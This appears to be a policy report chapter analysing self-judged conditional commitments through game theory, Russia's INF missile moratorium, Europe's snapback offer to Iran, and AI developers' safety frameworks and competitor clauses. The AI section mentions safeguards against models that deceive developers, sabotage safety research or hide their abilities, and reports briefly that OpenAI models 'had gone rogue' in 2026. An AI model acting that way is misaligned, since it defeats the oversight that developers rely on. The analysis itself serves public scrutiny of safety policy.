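When two sides each promise to cooperate at first and then copy the other's last move, they are playing tit-for-tat. This strategy works well as long as nobody makes a mistake. Suppose one government misreads a rival's exercise as a deployment and retaliates once. The rival retaliates in the next round, just as the first government returns to restraint, and they continue to alternate. In the assurance game from earlier in this report, a side gets 3 when it races alone and 0 when it restrains itself alone, so each would average 1.5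 a round, less than the 2 each would get if both raced all the time.

A second mistake may restore cooperation or turn the feud into a constant race. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only about half the time, however rare their mistakes are, though rarer mistakes slow the decline. Each player copies the other's last move, which was itself a copy of the move before. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, each player's chance of cooperating falls from 100 percent to about 75 percent after 35 rounds and keeps falling towards 50 percent.

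The figure of one half assumes that a side is as likely to mistake racing for restraint as restraint for racing. Intelligence services may well be more likely to see a threat that isn't there than to miss a real one. If they misread restraint 3 percent of the time and racing 1 percent, long-run cooperation falls to 25 percent. If they never miss racing but sometimes misread restraint, cooperation eventually stops for good.

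In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod used computer tournaments to compare remedies for unintended moves. A generous player overlooks some of the other side's apparent breaches. A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts the other side's retaliation without hitting back, which ends the feud. Generosity worked very well against players that made no allowance for mistakes, but contrition worked even better against players that did, because it restored cooperation quickly without leaving the player open to exploitation.

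Contrition requires a player to know that it was at fault. A government often knows this when it slips in carrying out a decision, such as when a unit crosses a border by accident. It seldom knows this when it misjudges a condition. If it misreads a rival's exercise, for example, both governments think they are the injured party. The remaining remedy is generosity, which means forgiving some apparent breaches. In the example with 1 percent errors, long-run cooperation rises from 50 percent to about 92 percent if each side forgives one apparent breach in ten, and to 98 percent if each forgives one in three. Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a rival that tried to exploit the milder version by always racing would get about 2.3 a round, compared with almost 4 if it always cooperated.

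But generosity also protects makers that cheat. An addressee that forgives half of all breaches deters a maker looking for a pretext no more than one that notices only half of them. In the example where C is 10 and trust is worth 18, an addressee that notices every false judgement can forgive up to 44 percent of them before cheating becomes worthwhile. One that notices 60 percent can forgive only about 7 percent of those it notices. An addressee can therefore forgive least when the evidence is poor, which is also when honest mistakes are most likely.

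George Downs and David Rocke studied this problem in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). In tacit bargaining, each state tries to influence the other through what it builds or refrains from building, without formal negotiation. They concluded that tit-for-tat is a poor guide for states that see each other's programmes imperfectly, and that a state should leave a margin for error before it retaliates. They were also cautious about how much tacit bargaining could achieve when intelligence is poor and each side is unsure what the other wants.

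### Russia's missile moratorium

On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it was leaving the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and accused Russia of breaking it with the 9M729 cruise missile. The next day Putin said that Russia would not deploy land-based missiles of the ranges the treaty banned in Europe or anywhere else until American ones appeared in the same region. According to Stefanovich's contribution to Bidgood and Revill, Putin repeated the offer that September in letters to the leaders of several dozen states.

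NATO governments rejected the moratorium almost immediately on the grounds that Russia was already violating it. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) cites a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report that Washington had told its allies about four Russian battalions armed with the 9M729 missile. The Federation of American Scientists has since found signs of a possible fifth. Russia replied that the treaty had never banned the missile because its range was under 500 kilometres, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Russian Proposal to Limit (U.S.) Missiles in Europe*.

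Putin (2020), in *Statement by Vladimir Putin on additional steps to de-escalate the situation*, tried to avoid this dispute. He conceded nothing about the missile's range but offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO countries took matching steps. He also proposed that the two sides inspect each other's sites, including Russian bases in Kaliningrad and American missile-defence sites in Europe whose launchers, Moscow suspected, could also fire offensive missiles. Stefanovich maintains that Russia deployed no INF-range missiles "of any meaningful scale" between 2019 and mid-2025. This claim is hard to reconcile with four or five battalions unless one accepts the Russian figure for the missile's range.

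On 4 August 2025 Russia's Foreign Ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium no longer existed. It cited Typhon, an American ground launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The US Army took Typhon to the Philippines for exercises in 2024, and troops equipped with it trained in Australia in July 2025. The ministry also objected to a launcher in a shipping container that the US Navy took to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise in 2023, and to a new American missile that flew farther than 499 kilometres in a test. It also cited American plans to station Typhon and the longer-range Dark Eagle in Germany, according to PBS's *Russia will no longer abide by self-imposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles* (2025).

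Russia could reasonably claim that the United States had deployed missiles in Asia, if a launcher that arrives for an exercise counts as deployed. Its claim about Europe was weaker, because the launcher on Bornholm had been there for an exercise and Washington was still reviewing the plan for Germany. The ministry itself wrote only that events were moving "towards the de facto deployment" of American missiles, as quoted in TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment*. Under Putin's original wording, American missiles in the Philippines would have freed Russia to deploy its own in Asia but not in Europe, yet Russia dropped the moratorium everywhere.

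The timing also suggests a pretext. On 1 August, three days before the ministry's statement, Putin announced that Russia was mass-producing the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile it first fired at Ukraine in November 2024. He also announced plans to station it in Belarus (CSIS, *What Trump’s Submarine Threat and Russia’s INF Exit Really Mean*). Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov later said that Moscow had to use such methods to "cool down overheated heads" in some NATO capitals (Komersant Ukrainian, *The Russian Foreign Ministry explains why Russia lifted the moratorium*). That sounds more like an attempt to pressure NATO than a finding about where American missiles were.

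Still, Russia had signaled the decision in advance. The Kremlin said in July 2024, after the announcement about Germany, that it would reconsider the moratorium. Ryabkov warned in June 2025 that it was "coming to its logical end", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia May End Moratorium on Intermediate-Range Missiles, Deputy FM Says* (2025). A state can also develop a missile as a precaution against a rival's deployment, without intending to deploy its own first. Russia may have sincerely expected American missiles in Germany and decided not to wait for them.

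The inequality helps to explain why the promise was weak. NATO believed that Russia was already cheating, so Russia had little trust to lose by breaking its word. If V is close to zero, it makes little difference how closely others are watching. The moratorium may have lasted six years because it required little of Russia for most of that time. Stefanovich acknowledges the argument that Russia lacked the technology and industry to build many such missiles. Once the Oreshnik was in production, keeping the moratorium would have meant leaving a finished weapon in storage.

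### Europe's offer to Iran

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The United Nations resolution endorsing the agreement let the remaining members bring back the old sanctions through a procedure called snapback. Thirty days after a complaint, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain or France could veto any attempt to keep them lifted, so no other country could stop the sanctions from returning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But the resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

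In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The following month Britain, France and Germany (the E3) offered to delay snapback once, for up to six months according to The Express Tribune (2025). Iran would have to resume direct talks with the United States without preconditions, comply again with its legal obligations to the IAEA, and address its stockpile of highly enriched uranium. In *Iran nuclear* (2025), a letter sent to the United Nations on 8 August, the E3 gave Iran until the end of the month and noted that Iran had not replied.

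The E3 started the 30-day procedure on 28 August but left the offer open. On 9 September Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo with the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, to restart cooperation. This did not satisfy the E3, who said in *IAEA Board of Governors on the JCPoA, September 2025* (2025) that Iran had to begin by "showing, not claiming" that it was meeting the conditions. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and on 27 September, New York time, the sanctions came back.

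In its closing statement, the E3 (2025) said it made its decision because Iran had not let inspectors back into its nuclear sites and had not sent the IAEA a report accounting for its highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons by the IAEA's measure if enriched further.

Iran's account does little to contradict either point. Middle East Eye reported Araghchi as saying that inspectors were in Iran "doing their job". But Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, notes that the IAEA had gained access to a power reactor and a research reactor that had not been bombed. Neither side published the Cairo agreement, and its signatories described it differently. Grossi said it set out clear procedures for inspections, while Araghchi said the two sides would discuss access at an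 appropriate time. The agreement apparently contained no timetable for visits to the damaged sites.

Iran mainly disputed the fairness of the conditions and the good faith of the people judging them. Its ambassador to the United Nations called the preconditions unrealistic. Araghchi said he had offered a "reasonable and actionable plan", according to The National's *Sanctions likely to be reimposed on Iran, Macron says* (2025), and suggested that France had made progress with him but could not get American approval. President Masoud Pezeshkian said Washington had demanded all of Iran's enriched uranium in return for a delay of only three months, and he expected another demand a few months later, according to L'Orient Today's *Iranian president says the United States demanded that Iran hand over all*.

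According to Iran International, Ali Larijani, Iran's top security official, said France had promised through Grossi to withdraw the snapback request if Iran reached an agreement with the IAEA, and had then broken that promise. If he was right, Iran had met a private condition that was not on the E3's public list. Private exchanges can make more progress than public ones, but outsiders can't tell who broke a promise made in them.

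The *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) rejected the whole procedure as illegal. It argued that the Europeans had failed to keep their side of the 2015 agreement and had then supported the attacks on Iran. The E3 denied any part in the attacks and maintained that it had kept its commitments throughout.

French President Emmanuel Macron gave Iran's account a little support. He said that Araghchi had "tried to make a reasonable offer" but lacked backing from others in the Iranian leadership, according to Iran International's *Snapback sanctions will be imposed on Iran by month's end, Macron says* (2025). In the same interview, more than a week before the deadline, he said he thought the return of sanctions was settled. The Arms Control Association's *Averting a Nuclear Crisis with Iran Post-Snapback* judged Iran's proposal insufficient but took it as a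 sign that Tehran wanted an extension, and urged Washington to test this.

An honest mistake about the inspections or the missing report seems unlikely. The condition about talks is harder to judge, because Iran could not hold them alone, and Pezeshkian said that American officials had failed to turn up for a meeting. The demand to "address" the uranium was also vague, and could have meant anything from giving a written account to handing over the whole stockpile. But the E3 faulted Iran for not sending a report, which was about the least they could have asked for. Iran could have reported on the uranium more easily than it could have shown it to anyone, because the stockpile was probably in tunnels at Esfahan behind an entrance that the strikes had blocked.

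That makes a pure pretext less likely, though it doesn't rule out American pressure. If Washington opposed a deal, accepting Iran's plan would have meant a quarrel with an ally, which would have given the E3 a reason to set demanding conditions. The E3's closing statement did not respond to this charge. Iran also had reasons to refuse even an offer it believed. In return for a few months' delay, it would have had to reveal the state of its most valuable nuclear material soon after two countries had bombed its facilities. In November Araghchi said that the United States and the E3 had "killed" the Cairo agreement, according to Iran International's *West ‘killed’ Cairo nuclear accord, Iran foreign minister says* (2025).

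The E3 exposed itself to more scrutiny than Russia had. It named two things that Iran had not done, and the IAEA could check both claims. Russia's Foreign Ministry described a trend and left its response to an internal analysis. A maker that gives reasons others can check raises q, even if it keeps the final decision for itself.

### Why makers insist on judging for themselves

Many conditional offers would probably not exist if the maker had to accept someone else's verdict on whether the condition was met. Suppose a government sees a 30 percent chance that its offer will bring a response worth 3, for an expected gain of 0.9. If an outside judge has a 10 percent chance of wrongly requiring it to take a step that leaves it worse off by 10, the expected loss of 1 exceeds the gain, and the government makes no offer. If it can judge for itself, it avoids that loss and makes the offer. The addressee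 gets a weaker promise than it would like, but may prefer that to none.

Finding an acceptable judge can also be difficult. The IAEA could say whether Iran had admitted inspectors, but not whether it was negotiating seriously with Washington. The Security Council could have considered both questions, but Russia and China have vetoes and opposed the return of sanctions. The E3 would have been unlikely to make its offer if Russia or China could have decided that Iran had done enough.

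Judging its own condition also protects the maker from an addressee that meets the condition's wording but defeats its purpose. Baker and colleagues give the example of Sears, which paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorized. The mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, paid workers for each piece of work, plus a bonus based on managers' opinions of their cooperation, innovation and dependability. In a typical year the bonus made up half of a worker's pay. Lincoln dealt with the same workers year after year, so it had much more to lose from judging them unfairly than Russia had from ending a promise that NATO never believed.

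Even that promise may have had some value. Stefanovich thinks the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. VCDNP's *Assessing the Prospects for Russia's INF 2.0 Proposal* summarizes Nikolai Sokov's argument that a public proposal doesn't have to meet all of the other side's concerns, as long as it gives the two sides something to discuss. He thinks Russia's later versions met that standard. In December 2021 Moscow proposed that neither country deploy such missiles where they could reach the other's territory, and talks the following month showed some potential for a new treaty. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended the talks.

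## Self-judged conditions in AI companies' safety policies

AI safety frameworks contain conditions about a company's own models and about its competitors. A company can test its own unreleased model for as long as it likes, but it knows much less about its competitors' models and safeguards. How much either kind of condition constrains the company depends largely on what it has to do when it can't tell whether the condition is met.

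### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of doubt

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for its previous models but could not rule it out for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without concluding that the model had this capability.

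One of the company's tests helps explain why. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored an average of 25 percent, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. This gap makes it hard to claim that the model would be no help, though a better plan doesn't show that a novice could make the weapon.

The safeguards Anthropic later listed include automated filters on users' questions and the model's answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described version 2.2 of the policy, then in force, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards had not been ready in time, the policy would have let Anthropic reduce the risk by other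 means until they were.

Requiring a company to be confident that a model is harmless before it forgoes safeguards can matter more than improving the tests. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is dangerous. Its tests are easier than the real task, so a dangerous model would do well on them 90 percent of the time and a harmless one 40 percent of the time. The chance that the model is dangerous rises to 36 percent if it does well and falls to 4 percent if it does badly. A company that promised safeguards for any model that was more likely than not to be dangerous would do nothing in either case. A company that promised them unless it was at least 95 percent sure that the model was harmless would apply them if the model did well.

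The burden of proof also affects the company's incentive to test. If the company must apply safeguards only when a model is proven dangerous, it can avoid them by running few tests or weak ones. It has a reason to pay for better tests if it must apply safeguards unless it can show that the model is safe.

The drawback is false alarms. In the example, 64 percent of the models that received safeguards would have been harmless. Anthropic could accept that risk with Opus 4 because it had already built the safeguards and could still sell the model. A false alarm that halted development for a year would be much harder to accept. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports Anthropic's later complaint that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome measures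 or even a pause. The developer still decides how much doubt is too much, and it will be tempted to tolerate more doubt as the promised action becomes more burdensome.

Outsiders also learn less from a precautionary decision than from a finding of danger. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), Anthropic later explained that its biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. This made it hard to use the thresholds as clear red lines at which the public and other companies could agree to act. A rival can reasonably reply that Anthropic's failure to rule out a risk is no reason for it to act.

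When a promised act takes little effort, a company can avoid a difficult judgement by acting whether or not the condition is met. Anthropic's policy once required any model that could automate entry-level AI research to have a written case about the risks of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate this work, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It had already promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, a condition that is much easier to judge than whether a model could replace a researcher.

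### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman called it the first OpenAI model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI reached that rating much as Anthropic had with Opus 4. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes three sets of tests. Passing all three was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, and it completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the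 safeguards against misuse.

The framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment when a company uses a model internally on a large scale. These should catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the High rating required these safeguards and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group also accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

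OpenAI denied this. It conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High cybersecurity rating alone required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts had confirmed the result.

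Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked the necessary autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

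The system card contains evidence for both sides. Irregular, a security company, tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. But American government testers saw it make meaningful progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote in its discussion of the hacking tests that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also acknowledged that it had no robust test or firm threshold for long-range autonomy.

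The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI had only part of the protection in place. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. The company acknowledged that this would not prevent harm well enough to meet its own standard for an internal safeguards report. OpenAI appears to have fallen short of its framework if the Midas Project's reading is correct, but under OpenAI's reading the requirement did not yet apply.

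OpenAI also treated doubt about cybersecurity differently from doubt about autonomy. It couldn't rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it acted as if it was. It also couldn't reliably measure long-range autonomy, but it took that lack of evidence as a reason not to act. If it had treated both doubts the way it treated the one about cybersecurity, the new reading of the framework might not have helped the company much.

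The timing weakens OpenAI's case. OpenAI wrote in the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future". It had about three months to settle what a High rating would require, but did not publish its clarification until the day a strict reading became inconvenient. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, and a similar rule here would favour the Midas Project. However, OpenAI itself drew attention to the ambiguity, and its explanation that it had thought about hacking mainly as a problem of misuse is plausible.

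The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had gone rogue, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

### Anthropic's promises about competitors

In version 3.0 of its safety policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause AI development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Appendix A of the new policy sets out what the company would do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

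| Scenario | Evidence required | Promised act | Does Anthropic promise delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
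| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic kept these three scenarios unchanged in version 3.4, published in July 2026. In April it had added a passage above them explaining that it might also hold back in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This leaves Anthropic free to do more than it has promised, but rivals can't rely on it doing so.

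The lead scenario resembles Plan C, Scott Alexander's hope that careful companies will build a lead and then use it to work on safety. The size of the lead limits how long the promise lasts. If Anthropic is six months ahead, considers three months a significant lead, and its nearest rival keeps going, it can stop for about three months before the promise lapses. It would then restart even if it still had no strong argument that its model was safe, unless it chose to wait for other reasons.

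Evidence of a lead is also hard to get. If four competitors each have an independent 10 percent chance of soon developing a highly capable model, the chance that none of them will is only about 66 percent. To be 90 percent sure that none will, Anthropic would have to be more than 97 percent sure about each one.

General upleveling is the promise whose condition is easiest to meet, because it requires only that one competitor have one better safeguard, and no highly capable model has to exist. Williams and Freund welcome it as support for a race to the top and encourage other companies to copy it. But it covers only improvements that Anthropic could make at about the same cost as its competitor or less, and a company might well adopt many of those without promising to.

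The first two rows of the table don't cover a company that is neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful competitors. If Anthropic is not clearly ahead and even one capable competitor is careless, it promises no delay beyond what its other policies require. It still makes some unilateral commitments, including maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The gap matters because people who worry about an AI race expect a careless competitor to be close behind.

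### When is a model "highly capable"?

The first two scenarios depend on the term "highly capable", so Anthropic can change both promises by redefining it. Under version 3.0, a model qualified if it could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI, though the company's tests covered only AI. By July 2026, the term referred directly to the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

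*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a company can now reach that threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and that the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. In July Anthropic added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough that the overall pace stayed constant or fell. Its reason was that such a trend need not accelerate, but the revision also narrowed the circumstances in which it would owe its competitors anything.

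On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its IPO prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model had not crossed the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

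Acting on a forecast makes sense when the evidence arrives late. In the same series of filings, Anthropic first warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later added that this had already happened. By the time it had proof, the faster research would already have produced its models. But a forecast is even harder to check than a test result, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

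The announcement may also have met half of the condition in the lead scenario, which applies if Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. The other half requires Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor is about to do the same. Anthropic wrote that it was evaluating the implications. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised on 5 November to release a report within weeks on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

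### "All competitors"

The scenario about careful competitors requires strong evidence about every one of them. If four competitors all meet the standard, and Anthropic recognises this for each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it will recognise that all four do with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Anthropic would therefore fail to recognise that they all meet the standard in roughly one case in three.

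Anthropic's mistakes about its four competitors may not be independent. If it learns about all four from the same outside body, it may get all of them right or all of them wrong, and the chance of getting all four right could be as high as 90 percent. The chance of making no mistakes also rises when fewer competitors are close to a highly capable model, since only those count. It is 81 percent with two such competitors and 90 percent with one.

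The calculation is less favourable when the competitors' behaviour is uncertain. Suppose each of the four has an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard and, if it does, a 90 percent chance of being recognised as having met it. Each then has a 72 percent chance of both, and the chance for all four is about 27 percent. A competitor that meets the standard itself still depends on the other three, so its chance of getting Anthropic to follow is 0.9 × 0.72³, or about 34 percent. With the values used earlier for an addressee, a gain of 10 if the maker acts and a loss of 4 from complying, it needs a chance of more than 40 percent. The promise would therefore not change its conduct, although it would if that competitor were the only one.

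A single competitor, even a careful one, can also prevent the condition from being met by keeping its safeguards secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. It also decides how hard to look for evidence, even though finding strong evidence would oblige it to match its competitors and perhaps to delay. The company encourages developers to invest in demonstrating their safety in ways others can understand, and intends to do so itself, but a competitor that doesn't want Anthropic to show restraint has little reason to do the same.

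The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is harsher about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. It calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that one of the rivals will never slow down. That goes too far as a criticism of Appendix A, because the lead and upleveling scenarios don't need everyone to cooperate, but it is a fair warning about the scenario that does.

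Doubt about competitors therefore makes the promise less likely to apply, whereas doubt about Opus 4 led Anthropic to apply the safeguards. Anthropic could instead have promised to match its competitors unless it had strong evidence that one of them was careless. That would have made the promise more useful to careful competitors but exposed Anthropic to any competitor that hid its carelessness well.

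### Permission to relax

Under the competitor clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a risk area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The company reasons that such a release would increase the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

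80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and runs a podcast about AI risk, sums up OpenAI's clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." The summary omits several limits. To relax its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

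Outsiders could check some of these limits by seeing whether OpenAI had made an announcement and examining the information it shared. The limit on overall risk is much harder to check. If two models would help the same attackers in the same way, the second adds little danger. But if each independently gives an attacker a 10 percent chance of success, the second raises the total chance from 10 to 19 percent. OpenAI would have to decide which case was closer to the truth, and it would have a commercial reason to prefer the first.

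The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the careless developer's also permits weak safeguards when that developer is very careless. If three companies have safeguards worth 8 on a scale of 10 and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 3, each of the three could weaken its safeguards almost to 3 and still meet this requirement, and only the limit on overall risk would prevent it from doing so.

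Other companies reserved similar freedom with fewer conditions. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended some measures for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. It did not promise to confirm a rival's conduct first or to remain more careful than the rival. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model reached the highest risk category only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so another company's release of an equally capable model could take Meta's model out of that category.

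Anthropic used to have such a clause too, as Williams and Freund describe. The first version of its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, in which case it would also press the American government to act. Version 3.0 starts with more modest measures, which Anthropic will strengthen if other developers are careful or if it has a clear lead.

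Anthropic can still use a competitor's carelessness to justify going ahead with a risky model. If that argument plays a major role in its decision, Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission. It must also publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards and how this affected the decision. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. These rules add people who might object, but all of them are part of Anthropic's own governance.

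### How a competitor might read the two clauses

A promise to match careful competitors and a permission to relax when competitors are careless differ most when a company knows little about its competitors. In that case, OpenAI's clause keeps the existing requirements in force, because the company has not confirmed that anyone was careless. Under Anthropic's clause, the company has no duty to adopt the stronger measures, because it lacks strong evidence that everyone is careful. With perfect information, the promise and the permission could lead to the same conduct.

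If every company started with strong safeguards and adopted OpenAI's clause, they could all keep those safeguards until a careless developer appeared. But companies that all started with modest safeguards and adopted Anthropic's second scenario could stay there indefinitely without breaking a promise, like the two parties described earlier that each say "I will restrain if you will." The upleveling promise might strengthen their safeguards by spreading cheap improvements, but it would not necessarily make any company delay.

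The permission to relax also works as a threat, because a careless competitor can see that its advantage may not last. Suppose two companies get the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier in the report every month for a year. If both are careful, each gets 4 a month, or 48 over the year. If one cuts corners, it gets 5 a month until the other relaxes its safeguards, and 2 a month after that. Cutting corners yields more than 48 only if the other company takes more than eight months to respond. The duty to rigorously confirm a rival's conduct helps prevent a company from relaxing its safeguards over a false alarm, but it also gives a careless competitor longer to benefit.

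A competitor will probably find a company's threat to relax its safeguards easier to believe than its promise to match a careful competitor. Relaxing safeguards lets the company release models sooner and spend less, so it has a commercial reason to carry out the threat, while keeping the promise means giving up those benefits. The permission is less reassuring to a careful competitor, because OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a third company however careful that competitor is.

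Anthropic's promise offers careful competitors more, since the company says it will not exploit their restraint. But they have to believe the promise will still exist when they need it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the new policy. A companion post by Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic made future coordination between AI companies harder by going back on earlier promises, even though it was right to admit that it would not keep them.

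In November 2026 Anthropic took several steps that did not depend on what its competitors did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described them as voluntary and unilateral, and added that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, giving up time that its competitors could use.

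Even so, Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, and that only Anthropic would decide when its security and alignment work was good enough to begin. The blog's author still believed that the company had delayed something, because Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently delayed training a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

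## Bringing in outside checks

Sometimes only the party that made a commitment can see whether it has kept it, as with Anthropic's delayed training run. An outsider can then help by supplying facts, giving an opinion on whether the condition is met, or deciding whether it is.

Each role takes away a different part of the maker's discretion. A maker that lets someone else supply the facts can't misreport them, but it still chooses how to interpret its own condition. In 2025 the IAEA reported which Iranian reactors its inspectors had visited, and the E3 decided that this was not enough to meet their condition. A maker that also invites an outside opinion can still disagree with it, but has to explain why. If an outsider decides whether the condition is met, the maker loses that judgement, though it may still refuse to act.

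Checking only the facts achieves little when the condition is vaguely worded. In the earlier example, the maker kept its promise only if others had at least a 56 percent chance of noticing a false judgement. Suppose inspectors catch 90 percent of lies about the facts, but others notice a strained reading of the wording only 30 percent of the time. A maker looking for a way out will report the facts honestly and stretch the wording. If an outside opinion raised the 30 percent to 70, the maker would do better to keep its promise. A precise condition leaves little room for interpretation, so checking the facts may be enough.

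### The nuclear initiatives of 1991 and 1992

In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow promised to withdraw thousands of nuclear weapons without any of these checks. In August 1991 Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within three days, but it left Bush and his advisers worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. START, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two countries had just signed, had taken about a decade to negotiate. As Bidgood and Revill recount, Bush also wanted to save money, and the US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear Tomahawk missiles from its surface ships.

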